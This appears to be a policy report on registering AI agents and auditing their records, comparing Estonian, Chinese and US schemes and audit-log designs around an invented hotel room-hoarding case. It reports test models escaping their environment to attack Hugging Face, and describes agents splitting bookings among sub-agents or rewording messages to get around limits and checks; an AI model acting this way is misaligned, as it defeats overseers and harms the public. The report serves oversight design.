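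Either way, Chinese authorities already have an advantage in resolution. Chinese law requires telephone, internet access and messaging companies to check their customers' real identities, so an agent code attached to an account with one of them would normally lead to a named person or firm. A common format would also help officials compare records from different companies, if the companies put the codes in their logs. It is unclear whether officials could use the codes to find a history of what the agents had done.

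### The register in the AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, published a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*, the law professor Ellen Goodman (2026) describes the worry behind the bill, which is that recommendation algorithms let platforms control what people see, and agents could let platforms control what people do. But truly independent agents could help people find better deals and avoid manipulative designs.

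The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), would give every user of a large online platform the right to appoint an agent to shop, post or change settings there. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the previous year. It would have to admit the agent on the same terms as the user. In return, the agents' providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law.

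1. A provider registers before any of its agents uses a platform's interface for agents. A person who runs an agent only for their own use counts as a provider too.
2. The FTC may let the provider register by self-attestation, which means declaring that it meets the terms. The FTC or an independent certification body then has up to 180 days to evaluate the registration.
3. The National Institute of Standards and Technology picks or writes technical standards that let platforms check an agent's identity and registration, and learn at once when a user has withdrawn permission.
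4. The FTC can deregister a provider if the provider or one of its agents breaks the duties in the act, such as protecting users' data and not acting against their interests.

Senator Mark Warner's office says in its *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) that registration is meant to keep out malicious software that poses as a helper, like the quiz app through which Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data. The summary refers to registered agents, but the draft registers providers. Meta could therefore cover all 10 million Muse users with one entry. That entry would not show the FTC who was behind a particular booking, so an investigator would still have to ask Meta. The register would be more useful for small, little-known providers.

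In July, the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) called the planned list a registry for trusted AI agents. The word "trusted" is too strong, because the FTC may have to rely on the provider's claims alone for up to six months. The draft is unclear about whether agents could use the platforms during that time.

Hadfield's scheme would enforce registration by penalizing businesses that deal with unregistered agents. Warner's draft says only that a platform "may" refuse them. That could be enough to get platforms to check, since they have a commercial interest in keeping out rival agents. The draft does more to limit refusals. A platform that rejects an agent on security grounds would have to report its reasons to the FTC and give the provider 14 days to fix the problem, and the provider could appeal. The reports would be public, without personal or commercially sensitive details. From them,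 officials would learn something about the agents that platforms turn away, which they could not learn from a list of approved providers.

This register would also miss agents that pass for their owners. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill assumes agents will use a separate access channel and does not address those that control a user's browser.

The draft does require an agent to keep real-time records of what it does for its user and to supply them on request. But the request must come from the user, who may also tell the agent to delete the records. If the FTC suspected a breach of the act, it could use its ordinary investigative powers to demand whatever records remained, but a user with a scheme to hide would presumably have had them deleted by then.

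The draft would also bar an agent from delegating its authority to a system run by another company without the user's express permission, and the new system would owe the user the same duties. This would create a record of consent each time a task moved to another company, but not in the hotel case, because the pricing firm ran all twelve sub-agents itself.

The hotel case shows a larger gap in the draft. Its duties protect the agent's user, but the people who complained about hotel prices were not the user. An agent that quietly held rooms off the market would have followed its owner's wishes without harming the owner. The travel site could exclude the agent for repeated fraud if the site had 50 million American customers and the scheme counted as fraud. Otherwise, the draft leaves such harms to a working group of federal agencies, which would propose ways to protect businesses and the government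 from fraud, misuse and mistakes by agents.

Warner introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and cited the attack in support of it. Davis Wright Tremaine summarises an investigation by the evaluation group METR, which found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unapproved message board and about 700 had carried out the attack. The register would not have listed any of them, because they were models under test that had escaped from their test environment and no consumer had authorised them. Another bill in Warner's package, the Secure AI Development Act, is more relevant to the attack because it would require secure testing before release.

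The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), introduced as S. 5051, keeps the FTC register and the duty to maintain auditable records. In July it was before the Senate Commerce Committee. If it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, Warner will have to introduce it again. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not settle who pays when an agent misreads a request. For example, a traveller who asks for "a good hotel in New York" may get a far more expensive room than expected.

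### Identities for the US government's own agents

In August 2026 Doug Cossa, the chief information officer for the American intelligence agencies, called for a common system of digital identities for AI agents. He was speaking at a defence intelligence conference about access to the government's own systems. The proposal does not cover Muse or a hotel's pricing agent, although the PYMNTS headline, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), makes it sound like a plan for agents in general.

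The concern was security. Under an approach known as zero trust, no user or device is trusted automatically and each gets as little access as possible, but an agent that works independently needs a lot of access. Cossa proposes giving each agent something like a birth certificate, so that a system can identify it before setting its permissions. The government had no unified system for this across its agencies. Cossa's office had paid for a shared identity service and planned to begin testing it in working conditions in the autumn.

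These ought to be the easiest agents for a government to register, because it owns or hires the systems they run on and can order agencies to use a common identifier without passing a law about private business. It had yet to do so by August, which suggests that registering agents run by thousands of private companies will take considerably longer. But the tests should produce useful evidence, for instance on whether an agent keeps its identifier when it moves between agencies or changes its model.

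### How the schemes compare

The table compares each scheme, as planned, with the four conditions for state legibility. No country has yet shown that its scheme works at scale.

| | Estonia's agent code | China's standard | AI AGENT Act | US intelligence proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What gets a code or entry | A person, for software acting in that person's name | An AI agent | An agent's provider | An agent that uses government systems |
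| Is it compulsory? | No | Probably not | Only for using large platforms' agent interfaces | Agencies could be ordered to use it |
| Who can look it up | Authorities, and services that deal with the agent | Unclear | The FTC; platforms can check registration | Presumably the agencies that use it |
| Does it lead to a history? | Not by itself; RIA is working on traceability | Unclear | Yes, except for records the user has deleted | Unclear |
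| Resolution | Strong, though e-residents may be hard to reach | Depends on who issues the codes | To the provider, who may know the user | Likely within government |
| Standard fields | For mandates, but not yet for actions | For identity codes, where companies adopt them | Planned | A common identity is the aim |
| Coverage | Low at first | Unknown | Partial, and only on large platforms | Government systems only |
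| Legal authority | Partly, if parliament passes the bill | Unclear | For breaches of the act, if Congress passes it | Over the government's own systems |

A government could combine the Estonian and American approaches. Estonia's scheme has a much stronger link to a named person than anything in the American bill, but it is voluntary, and Warner's condition for access gives providers a reason to register. A travel site could require both a registered provider and an agent code that leads to the principal. In the hotel case, the authority would then get the pricing firm's name from the provider's entry and the hotel's name from the code, provided that Estonia's scheme admitted companies again.

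Totals from the three countries would not be comparable, because each country would count something different. If all 10 million Muse users came under each scheme, the American register would have one entry, for Meta, and an Estonian-style register would have up to 10 million, one per user. A Chinese-style system could have many more if every sub-agent needed its own code, or far fewer if Meta treated Muse as a single agent.

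People abroad would not automatically be able to use the codes either. If a French hotel received a booking with an Estonian agent code, staff who knew the format could tell from the first digit that software had made the booking, but they would need access to the Estonian register to find the agent's owner. The Estonian government wants to discuss recognition of its agent identities with the rest of the EU once it has tested the system. Until other countries agree to recognise them, foreign authorities will have to ask Estonia for the name of an agent's owner.

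## What an agent's history must contain to be audited

The consumer authority can find out whom to contact from a register, but before it can fine anyone, it needs the agent's history to establish what the agent did and which rule that broke. Most companies that run agents already keep some kind of log, but usually to find out why their software failed, and it may leave out the facts on which an official finding depends.

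### Debugging logs and audit records

Suppose the pricing firm's agent fails to update a price one night. An engineer opens the log, finds an error message from the travel site and changes the code. The log can omit every step that worked, because the engineer is looking for the one that failed, and it can use abbreviations that only the firm's staff understand. If the change doesn't fix the problem, the update fails again the next night and the engineer can try again.

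An authority that fines a firm must be able to defend its finding if the firm challenges it. It must show that this agent made these bookings, for this customer and under this permission, and that nobody has since changed the evidence. Records of successful steps matter more than records of errors here, because all 65 reservations went through without a fault. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) points out that traditional logs typically capture events such as "payment executed" but do not clearly link the payment to what the user wanted, who approved it or how the instruction passed from one agent to another.

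Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe what an auditor is trying to produce as a verdict with five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action being examined, c is the context in which the agent took it, and ν is the verdict under a stated rule, "comply" or "violate". The responsible component, or chain of components, is r, and σ is the guarantee that protects the record from alteration. Each part depends on one condition, and if any condition fails, the verdict is incomplete or there is no good reason to trust it.

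### The five conditions

An auditor must be able to tell from the record what the agent did. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records a call to a database but omits the query and the data that came back. In the hotel case, the equivalent would be twelve entries that each give only a time and "travel site: success". The authority could not tell from these whether the agent had reserved rooms, cancelled them or only looked up prices. The paper therefore measures both the share of relevant actions that appear in the record and the share of necessary fields that are preserved for each action. If an auditor needs the time, site, operation, number of rooms and dates of stay, the twelve entries cover all of the actions but only 40 per cent of the fields.

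The share of actions logged is harder to measure than the share of fields, because finding unlogged actions requires an outside count, such as the travel site's own list of bookings.

Complete records of individual actions can still mislead if they omit the context. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. The record omits that a policy check had blocked the agent's first email and that a person had approved a reworded version. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether the agent acted properly or got around the check. In the hotel case, the travel site might have refused a single request for 65 rooms before the pricing agent split it among twelve sub-agents. An authority that saw only the twelve successful bookings could not conclude that the agent had evaded a limit.

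Current tools rarely record retries, approvals and handovers as separate stages. Gaps are also hard to interpret, since a missing approval may mean nobody approved the action or nobody recorded the approval. Markers at the start and end of each stage might resolve this ambiguity, but Nian and colleagues regard this as an open problem.

The record must also contain the information needed to apply the rule being checked. Nian and colleagues concentrate on rules that software can check, such as one requiring a user's approval before an agent uses a certain tool. An auditor applying such a rule may find that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the record is insufficient to decide. For example, a rule might require agents to remove names from customer data before sending it outside the company. If the log does not mark which data came from customers, an auditor cannot tell whether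 the agent complied. The paper includes a short proof that a rule is undecidable if it depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, however many entries there are.

An authority therefore has to decide which rules it will want to enforce, and specify the fields it needs for them, before the conduct takes place. For some laws, no set of fields can settle whether an agent complied. Many consumer laws prohibit "unfair" or "misleading" conduct, for example, and an official with a good record of the facts would still have to judge whether the conduct was unfair.

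Attribution fails when the record identifies only the agent that acted. In one of the paper's examples, agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses another company's add-on to fetch sensitive data. The log shows B's request, but not that A began the task or that B chose the add-on while it was running. An auditor can identify the last agent in the chain but not who caused the disclosure. In an example from Kühlewind and Birkholz, a traveller asks an agent for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket with no right to cancel. The traveller's agent had dealt with a booking agency's agent, which had dealt with an airline's. Without linked records, the traveller cannot tell which of them to ask for a refund.

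None of this helps if the firm can rewrite the record. Nian and colleagues grade a record's integrity from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, a hash chain exposes later changes. At level 3, the record has digital signatures that outsiders can check for themselves. With a level 0 record, the authority could not rule out that someone at the pricing firm had added an approval after the complaints arrived. Nian and colleagues found protection against tampering in only two of the earlier approaches they reviewed.

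### A sample history and an audit

The invented history below covers both the night when the pricing agent reserved the rooms and the cancellations a week later. The owner's hotel is number 17 of the firm's 60. For brevity, the history groups the twelve sub-agents' bookings into two entries.

| Entry | Time | Who acted | For whom | Action | Permission from | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
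| 1 | 1 June, 10:04 | Hotel owner | Hotel 17 | Signs up to "increase revenue"; lets the agent set prices and make bookings | – | Hotel owner |
| 2 | 14 June, 02:10 | Pricing agent | Hotel 17 | Starts 12 sub-agents that may reserve refundable rooms | Entry 1 | Nobody |
| 3 | 14 June, 02:12 | Sub-agents 1–7 | Hotel 17 | Reserve 40 refundable rooms in the town | Entry 2 | Nobody |
| 4 | 14 June, 02:13 | Sub-agents 8–12 | Hotel 17 | Reserve 25 refundable rooms in the town | Entry 2 | Nobody |
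| 5 | 21 June, 02:05 | Pricing agent | Hotel 17 | Starts 2 sub-agents that may cancel rooms | Entry 1 | Nobody |
| 6 | 21 June, 02:06 | Sub-agents 13–14 | Hotel 17 | Cancel all 65 rooms | Entry 5 | Nobody |

Suppose the law forbids an agent to reserve more than ten refundable rooms for one principal in a day unless a person has approved those reservations beforehand. The auditor picks out the reservations of 14 June, entries 3 and 4, and adds up the rooms for hotel 17. The total is 65, so the agent needed approval. Nobody gave it, and the general permission in entry 1 does not mention any particular reservation, so the agent broke the rule.

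To see who was responsible, the auditor traces the permissions from entries 3 and 4 back to entry 2, and then to entry 1. The pricing agent, which the firm configured and ran, decided to reserve the rooms, while the owner had agreed to bookings only in general terms. This suggests the firm was responsible, although the history does not show why the agent concluded that empty rooms would increase revenue.

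Without the "Approved by" column, the auditor could still show that the agent reserved 65 rooms for hotel 17, but could not tell whether it had broken the rule, because the firm's staff might have approved them. More entries without that column would not help. The word "Nobody" is stronger evidence than a name would be, because the firm has no reason to invent an entry that counts against it.

Losing only the "For whom" column would do less damage, because the authority could still trace the permissions to the owner of hotel 17. If the "Permission from" column were also missing, the 65 rooms could have been one or two for each of the firm's 60 hotels. The rule allows that, so the authority would have no case against anyone.

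### What the experiments found

Nian and colleagues support their framework with three separate studies, none of which tests a single system against all five conditions.

One study looked for security flaws in the code of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. A scanning program called Agent Audit reported 617 findings, 269 of them critical. About 64 per cent concerned tools that accept input from the language model without checking it. Nian and colleagues reason that such a tool cannot produce trustworthy records of what the agent did, and that projects with basic security gaps are unlikely to meet the harder requirements of an audit. They acknowledge that this evidence is indirect. A project can have a serious security flaw and still keep a good log, and six open-source projects are weak evidence of what companies run in private.

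A second experiment measured how much keeping better records slows an agent. A program called Aegis intercepts each call after the model has chosen a tool and before the tool runs. It allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide, and writes a signed entry in a hash chain. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had prepared, though an attacker who had studied it might do better. It wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2 per cent). Over 1,000 consecutive calls the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of delays were no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so users would not notice the delay. Aegis identifies the agent that made a call more reliably than the chain of agents behind it, and the hotel authority most needs the chain.

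The remaining study tested whether an auditor can do without logs. Its method, implicit execution tracing, uses a secret key to shift each agent's choice of words slightly, much like a watermark. Someone who holds the keys can later work out which agent wrote which part of a text. In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87 per cent of the text to the right agent. In a harder test that removed everything that identified the agents, its score for naming the agent was only 21.5 to 24.5 per cent, against 0 to 4.2 per cent for other methods.

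Such scores might help an investigator decide where to look next, but they are much too low to support a fine. The method identifies who wrote something, not whether an action broke a rule, and a booking request contains few words to analyse. It also works only if someone has built the keys into the agents beforehand, and an operator with something to hide would not do that.

### Right to History and Proof of Execution

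Two other designs from 2026 produce tamper-evident records with little overhead, but for different users. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) is about people who run agents on their own computers, where no company keeps a central log. Zhang argues that they are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what those agents do, and has written a program called PunkGo to provide one. Every action passes through PunkGo before the agent takes it.

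1. PunkGo checks whether the agent has permission for this kind of action on this target, and refuses if it does not.
2. It charges the action to the agent's budget, so that one agent cannot flood the system.
3. If the action is of a kind that the user has marked as risky, it waits for a person to approve it.
4. It adds the action to a log that agents cannot edit.

Only people can create agents in this system, so the pricing agent could not have started twelve sub-agents by itself. An agent may, however, pass some of its permissions to another existing agent.

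PunkGo arranges the fingerprints of its entries in a Merkle tree, whereas Aegis uses a chain. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one fingerprint, the root, remains. For a log of 10,000 entries, this takes 14 rounds. To prove that an entry belongs to the log, the user needs to supply one neighbouring fingerprint from each round, which comes to 448 bytes at 32 bytes each. A firm that kept such a log could prove that it contained a particular booking without handing over the entries for its other customers. In Zhang's tests, PunkGo handled about 400 actions per second with a median delay of less than 1.3 milliseconds.

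Anyone who relies on the log must trust the PunkGo program and the computer it runs on, because a person with full administrative control can stop the program, edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree. On a personal computer that person is usually the owner, so the log gives an owner good evidence of what a misbehaving agent did but is weak evidence against an owner under investigation. Regularly depositing the root with an outsider would help, as it would with a chain, but Zhang leaves this and tamper-resistant hardware for later.

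*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) focuses more on companies whose supervisors may ask whether each step of an agent's work was authorised. Its design has four components. A planner, normally a language model, proposes an action, and a gateway allows or refuses it. An effector, the only component with the passwords and keys to change anything, carries it out, and a recorder signs and seals the entry. The whole process is governed by a "contract" that lists the principal, the permissions and the period for which they are valid.

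Afterwards, a validator checks the record to confirm that the contract was in force, that the gateway had allowed every action with an outside effect, that no such action followed a refusal, and that the chain of entries is intact. It also compares the recorded inputs and software versions with those needed to replay the work. The agent receives a certificate only if every check passes. Rhodes and Kang illustrate this with an agent that looks up two weeks of a company's share prices. If the agent then tried to place an order with a broker, the gateway would refuse, and any later trade in the record would make validation fail.

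In a preliminary test on one machine, the design added about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal task and 4.4 per cent to the time for a batch of parallel tasks. A typical eight-event history compressed to about 1.1 kilobytes.

The certificate depends on whoever runs the gateway and the recorder, and on the effector being the agent's only way to act. An agent with a second set of passwords could make changes that never enter the record. In the hotel case, the pricing firm would probably run every component, and it would also draft the contract. If the contract let the agent reserve refundable rooms without a limit, the room scheme would earn a valid certificate. An authority could rely on these certificates far more if the law prescribed some of the contract's terms and an independent company ran the recorder. Kühlewind and Birkholz require independence in their architecture because an agent's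 record of itself does not give outsiders proof that would hold up if the agent later denied its actions.

### What builders of agents disclose

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examines how much the public can learn about controls of this kind. It covers 63 documents published since 2020, of which 46 are research papers and the rest are sources such as technical manuals, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Shi and DiFranzo coded which functions of the "harness" each document made clearly visible. The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, sets its permissions and records its actions.

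| Function | Artifacts in which it was clearly visible | Share of the 63 |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent reaches its tools | 40 | 63% |
| Records for monitoring the agent | 37 | 59% |
| Where a person or policy can stop an action | 6 | 10% |
| Whether the checker is independent of the agent | 4 | 6% |
| How to undo or repair an action | 2 | 3% |
| How a user or affected person can challenge an action | 1 | 2% |

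The low figure for stopping points matters to the consumer authority because where these points fall determines whether the owner or the firm had a real chance to prevent the reservations. Shi and DiFranzo note that a confirmation comes too late if it arrives after a payment or message has gone out. The figure for challenges matters more to the 300 people who complained. They never used the agent, so even a perfect log at the pricing firm would not help them unless they could identify the booking and had somebody to complain to.

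The counts do not measure how common or effective these controls are in systems that companies run. A company may have excellent controls that it keeps private, or may describe controls that work badly. Shi and DiFranzo chose artifacts because they had a lot of detail about how agents run, so a random sample might have shown even less. But researchers writing about a new way to use tools have little reason to describe a complaints procedure, which probably explains some of the low numbers. An authority with the power to demand internal documents could find out much more.

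### Split histories, formats, volume and storage

In practice, the authority would have to assemble the sample history from the separate logs of the pricing firm, the travel site and the company that rents out the model, although it looks like one company's record. Nian and colleagues add that people routinely copy an agent's output into emails and reports, which removes the information about its source.

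Kühlewind and Birkholz would let each party keep its own record and link the records with a shared identifier sent with every request. The travel site would log what it received, regardless of what the agent reported. If the pricing firm deleted entry 4, the site's record of 25 rooms would still carry the task's identifier, so the authority would see that something was missing.

Such links are much less useful if every record has a different format. PunkGo sorts all actions into "observe", "create", "mutate" and "execute". Proof of Execution distinguishes events with no effect, those that change stored data and those with an external effect. Kühlewind and Birkholz name the operation, as in "create_event" for a calendar. The same hotel reservation could be an "execute" in one log, an "external" effect in another and a "create_booking" in the third, and an official could recognize it as a reservation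 only in the third. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes another format, which includes a package of evidence for regulators to inspect.

Agents' histories take up little space if companies store only the essentials. If 2.5 million agents each made 100 requests a day, and their histories were as compact as those of Rhodes and Kang, they would take up about 34 gigabytes a day. Six months of records would fit on a single large hard drive. But an agent reads web pages and documents before it acts, and an auditor may need to know what it read. Storing that material at 100 kilobytes per request would take 25 terabytes a day, or about 4,500 terabytes over six months.

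Keeping only a fingerprint of each page saves space, and Kühlewind and Birkholz also recommend it for privacy. Auditors can use a fingerprint to confirm that a page someone produces later is the one the agent read, but nobody can recreate a deleted page from it. If the pricing agent had read an article recommending the room scheme and the website later removed the article, the authority would know only that the agent had read something.

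Companies also keep records for different lengths of time. Suppose the AI company deletes its logs after 30 days, the pricing firm after six months (the EU AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems, according to Zhang), and the travel site after seven years. The agent reserved the rooms in June, and by January the authority has enough complaints to open a case. It can still get the bookings from the travel site, but the instructions to the sub-agents and the owner's permission have been deleted. A common minimum period would avoid this, though it would require companies to keep more personal data for longer.

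### The reasons an agent gives

An agent's log may contain explanations as well as actions. The pricing agent might have written that it held the rooms "in case a tour group needed them". That explanation would help the firm, and it might be true. But a language model produces an explanation in the same way as any other text, and nothing ensures that the explanation matches whatever led to the booking, even if it is signed. Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that acted may also generate the explanation and the validation used to justify its action.

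An auditor should therefore test the explanation against the other entries. If the agent expected a tour group, the history might show a search for one, or an enquiry from a travel company. If the agent raised hotel 17's prices minutes after the last reservation, the explanation is much harder to believe. The auditor could also run the agent again with one fact changed, such as telling it that hotel 17 was already full. If it still reserved the rooms, it probably had some reason other than pushing up the price of its own rooms. This test would show how the agent tends to behave, which is weaker evidence than a record of what happened on 14 June.

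Human instructions are often better evidence of purpose than the agent's explanation. If the owner had written "keep the other hotels full until Friday", the authority would hardly need that explanation. In the sample history, the owner asked only for more revenue, so a law against deliberate manipulation might not apply to anyone. The ten-room rule still applies because it doesn't depend on intent.

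### The IETF's session on tracing delegation

A common format for these records would probably have to come from a standards body. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is considering one called AUDIT. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a request, made in May, for a session aimed at forming a working group, the kind of team that writes IETF standards. The IETF declined that request on 6 July, but a session took place at its meeting in San Francisco on 14–20 November 2026.

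The proposal has three main parts.

- A common data model would define the fields of an audit record. This is the only part that Kühlewind lists as entirely new. The architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz divides records into four types, which cover conversations with users, actions, delegations and changes in permission.
- Extensions to existing web standards would carry the shared identifier, and the name or code of whoever the agent is acting for, from one company to the next.
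- Detailed rules would adapt two existing IETF frameworks to agents. One lets a computer prove what software it was running, and the other enters records in a log that nobody can rewrite.

In the sample history, entries 2 and 5 would be delegation records, and entries 3, 4 and 6 would be action records. Entry 1 would become two records, one for the owner's instruction and one for the permission that came with it.

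The IETF's agenda shows how early this work is. The chairs allowed 90 minutes and barred presentations of specific technical solutions. They gave 15 minutes to three use cases, from consumers, companies that set up cloud services, and people who need to audit speech and text. The longest item was a 30-minute open discussion of what the group should cover. The breadth of the proposal may be an obstacle. The auditing draft draws on about ten other specifications, some of them still drafts, according to the minutes of a June meeting on the authorisation standard OAuth (IETF, 2026).

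No decision to form a working group was public by early December. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme of the week, and worries that identifiers meant for tracing could let different services piece together one person's activities. Kühlewind and Birkholz also recognise this risk, and suggest that an agent could use a different identifier with each service, or that only a chosen auditor should be able to decrypt a shared identifier.

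Even a finished standard would depend on the companies that keep the records. Kühlewind and Birkholz state that their architecture does not handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or companies that all collude. The travel site in the hotel case might earn a commission on every room and so gain from the higher prices. If it kept no record of cancelled reservations, the authority would have only the pricing firm's account of them.

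## How a regulator would query agent records, and what the law allows

Even if the pricing firm and the travel site keep good records, the consumer authority needs a practical way to request them and a legal right to receive them. It could write to each company, but the replies would come slowly and in different formats. With a standard interface, an official's software could send a request and the company's software could return the records within minutes. That speed would also make it easy to ask for far too much, so the design has to specify what officials must show before they get an answer and what record is kept of their request.

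### Three kinds of request

An interface for agent records must support three kinds of request, one each for querying, auditing and mapping. The division is this report's synthesis, and no law or technical standard sets it out in this form.

| | Resolve an identifier | Retrieve a history | Ask for totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official supplies | The agent identifier, and the time and nature of one act | The agent or responsible entity, a start and end date, the kinds of action, and the suspected breach | What to count, the period, the place and the groupings |
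| The official receives | The responsible entity's name and address for legal papers, and the company that runs the agent | Entries in standard fields, evidence that nobody has altered them, and a list of gaps | Numbers without names, and the share of companies that answered |
| Proof of legal authority | A credential signed by the authority, a legal basis and a case number | The same, with a reasoned demand that a senior official or a judge has approved | A credential and a legal power to study the market |
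| Record of the request | Who asked, when, why, and what came back | The same, with a fingerprint of the records and a date for deleting them | The full question and answer, which the authority should normally publish |

The official has to give the time of the act because the agent may have changed hands since. A request for a name should return nothing about the agent's other acts, because otherwise every such request would become a search through somebody's affairs.

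A company's software can check an official's credential in milliseconds, but a person has to judge whether the official has a good reason to ask before the request goes out. The company also needs a chance to object before it hands over an agent's history. Because logs expire, the official should be able to order the company to preserve the records immediately and argue about access later. Keeping them for a few weeks costs the company little, and the official doesn't see them during that time unless access is granted.

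An official can use totals to identify someone, even if the totals contain no names. Suppose an official asks how many principals cancelled more than 50 rooms in a region in June, and the answer is 20. The official then asks the same question but leaves out one small street, and the answer is 19. If there is only one hotel on that street, the official now knows that its owner cancelled more than 50 rooms. Refusing to give totals below ten would not prevent this. The keeper of the records has to compare each question with earlier ones, or add a small random error to the answers.

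### The hotel complaints, request by request

The authority begins with one identifier and the time of one booking, 02:12 on 14 June. It submits a request to resolve the identifier and receives the name and address of the pricing firm. It orders the firm to preserve its June records, then asks for every entry connected with that booking and any other refundable rooms the same principal reserved in the town that month. It receives the history of the 65 reservations and cancellations made for hotel 17. It does not receive the prices the agent set for the firm's other 59 hotels, because the suspected breach does not involve them.

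To find out whether hotel 17 is an exception, the authority asks every company whose agents book rooms for its June totals in the region. In this invented case, the companies that reply report 6,000 cancelled rooms and 3,800 principals. Twenty of those principals cancelled 1,300 rooms, an average of 65 each. The other 3,780 cancelled 4,700 rooms, little more than one each. Most of the cancellations therefore look like ordinary travellers changing their plans, but the 20 principals account for more than a fifth of the total and deserve a closer look.

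The authority still has no names for that group. It would have to request each one separately, and it could cite the totals as its reason. An official who can define any pattern as suspicious can obtain almost any name, so a judge or senior official should ask how many innocent people would fit the same description. The count of 20 may also be too high, since a principal who uses two booking companies is counted twice unless both companies use the same code for that person.

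### Three places to keep the records

How quickly the authority gets answers depends largely on who holds the records. Every company could send copies of its records to a central state database, perhaps each night. Companies could instead keep the records and answer when an official asks. Or licensed intermediaries, independent of the companies that run agents, could hold copies or fingerprints of the records and handle the requests. EU trading firms already use licensed companies of this kind, called approved reporting mechanisms, to report their transactions to regulators.

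| | Central state database | Records stay with companies | Regulated intermediaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes, once the data have arrived | Days or weeks, and the slowest company delays a total | Minutes if they hold full copies, longer if they hold only fingerprints |
| Cost | High for the state and for every company that reports | Low until an official asks | Fees for companies, and inspections for the state |
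| Security | One break-in can expose everyone | Each break-in exposes fewer people, but suspects hold the evidence against them | Several targets, each attractive to thieves |
| Completeness | Good for companies that report | Depends on how long each company keeps its logs, and on its honesty | Good for companies that have an intermediary |

Leaving records with companies works well for looking up a name or a single agent's history, but badly for calculating totals. If an official asks 50 companies for records, and each has a 95 per cent chance of answering on time, the chance that all 50 will is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. The official will usually have to wait or work with an incomplete total. If one of the companies is a suspect, the request also alerts it to the inquiry.

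A central database avoids both problems, but it holds the records of millions of people who are not suspected of anything. Intermediaries would keep those records from officials until they had a reason to see them. However, an intermediary funded by the companies it monitors may be reluctant to report that one of them has stopped sending data.

A mixed system is probably best. The state needs a small register for resolving identifiers, but the full histories can stay with the companies. Each company would deposit a nightly fingerprint of its log with an intermediary and report a few standard totals in advance. An authority would then have to wait only for the full histories, which it needs least often.

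### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Securities trading already has a very large central database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). After the flash crash of May 2010, American regulators needed nearly five months to publish a full account, partly because each market kept its own records. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the stock exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that supervises brokers, to build the CAT as a single record of every order in American shares and options. A company owned by the exchanges and FINRA, rather than a government agency, operates it under the SEC's rules.

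A broker gives each customer account a code and attaches it to every order from that account. Each firm that handles the order reports what it did, with a timestamp, by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. When a broker sends the order to an exchange, both report the handover under a shared reference, and the system joins their reports into one history. The broker also scrambles the customer's social security number, and the system turns the result into a customer code that is the same at every broker. An official can therefore see that accounts with three brokers belong to one person before learning who that person is.

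The shared reference serves the same purpose as the shared identifier that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose for agents' records. A common customer code would also keep the consumer authority from counting a principal who used two booking companies as two people.

The hotel scheme resembles spoofing, an offence in which a trader places orders they intend to cancel, to give a false impression of demand. Investigators can detect spoofing because trading records include cancelled orders as well as completed trades. A law on booking records would have to cover cancelled reservations for the same reason.

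CAT takes in hundreds of billions of records on a busy day. A system for 2.5 million agents making 100 requests each a day would receive 250 million, roughly a thousandth as many, so volume alone would not prevent a regulator from building a database of agents' actions. Standardizing the records would be harder, because a share order has a few dozen well-defined fields, while an agent may book a room, write to a landlord and edit a spreadsheet in the same minute. Even though the securities industry already agreed on what an order was, CAT did not include full customer information until 2024, twelve years after the SEC required it.

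In 2016 the SEC estimated that the central system would cost at most $55 million a year to run, but the budget for 2025 was close to $250 million, not counting what brokers spend preparing their reports. In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that divided the cost of each trade equally between the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange or other body responsible for the market. But the exchanges could pass their third on to brokers, who objected that they might end up paying for everything. In July 2025 a federal appeals court found that the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges do this and had not updated its cost estimate. The court threw out the formula and sent the matter back to the SEC. A legislature that wants a similar system for agents should decide who pays before anyone builds it.

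The SEC has also had to reduce the personal data it collects. The original plan would have put social security numbers and dates of birth into the system, but in 2020 the SEC agreed to leave out the numbers and keep only the year of birth. Investors sued in 2024, arguing that collecting everyone's trades without suspicion was an unlawful search. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring names, addresses and years of birth for most individual American customers. An official can still follow one customer's orders across the whole market, but has to ask a broker for the customer's name.

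At the start of 2026, CAT was still collecting orders, but without those names, and it had no settled funding. It has in effect moved towards a mixed design, in which the central system records actions and companies keep the identities. This is good evidence that officials can study a market without holding a list of everyone in it. It is weaker evidence that the public would accept such a system for agents, since an agent's history may reveal much more about a person's life than their share trades do.

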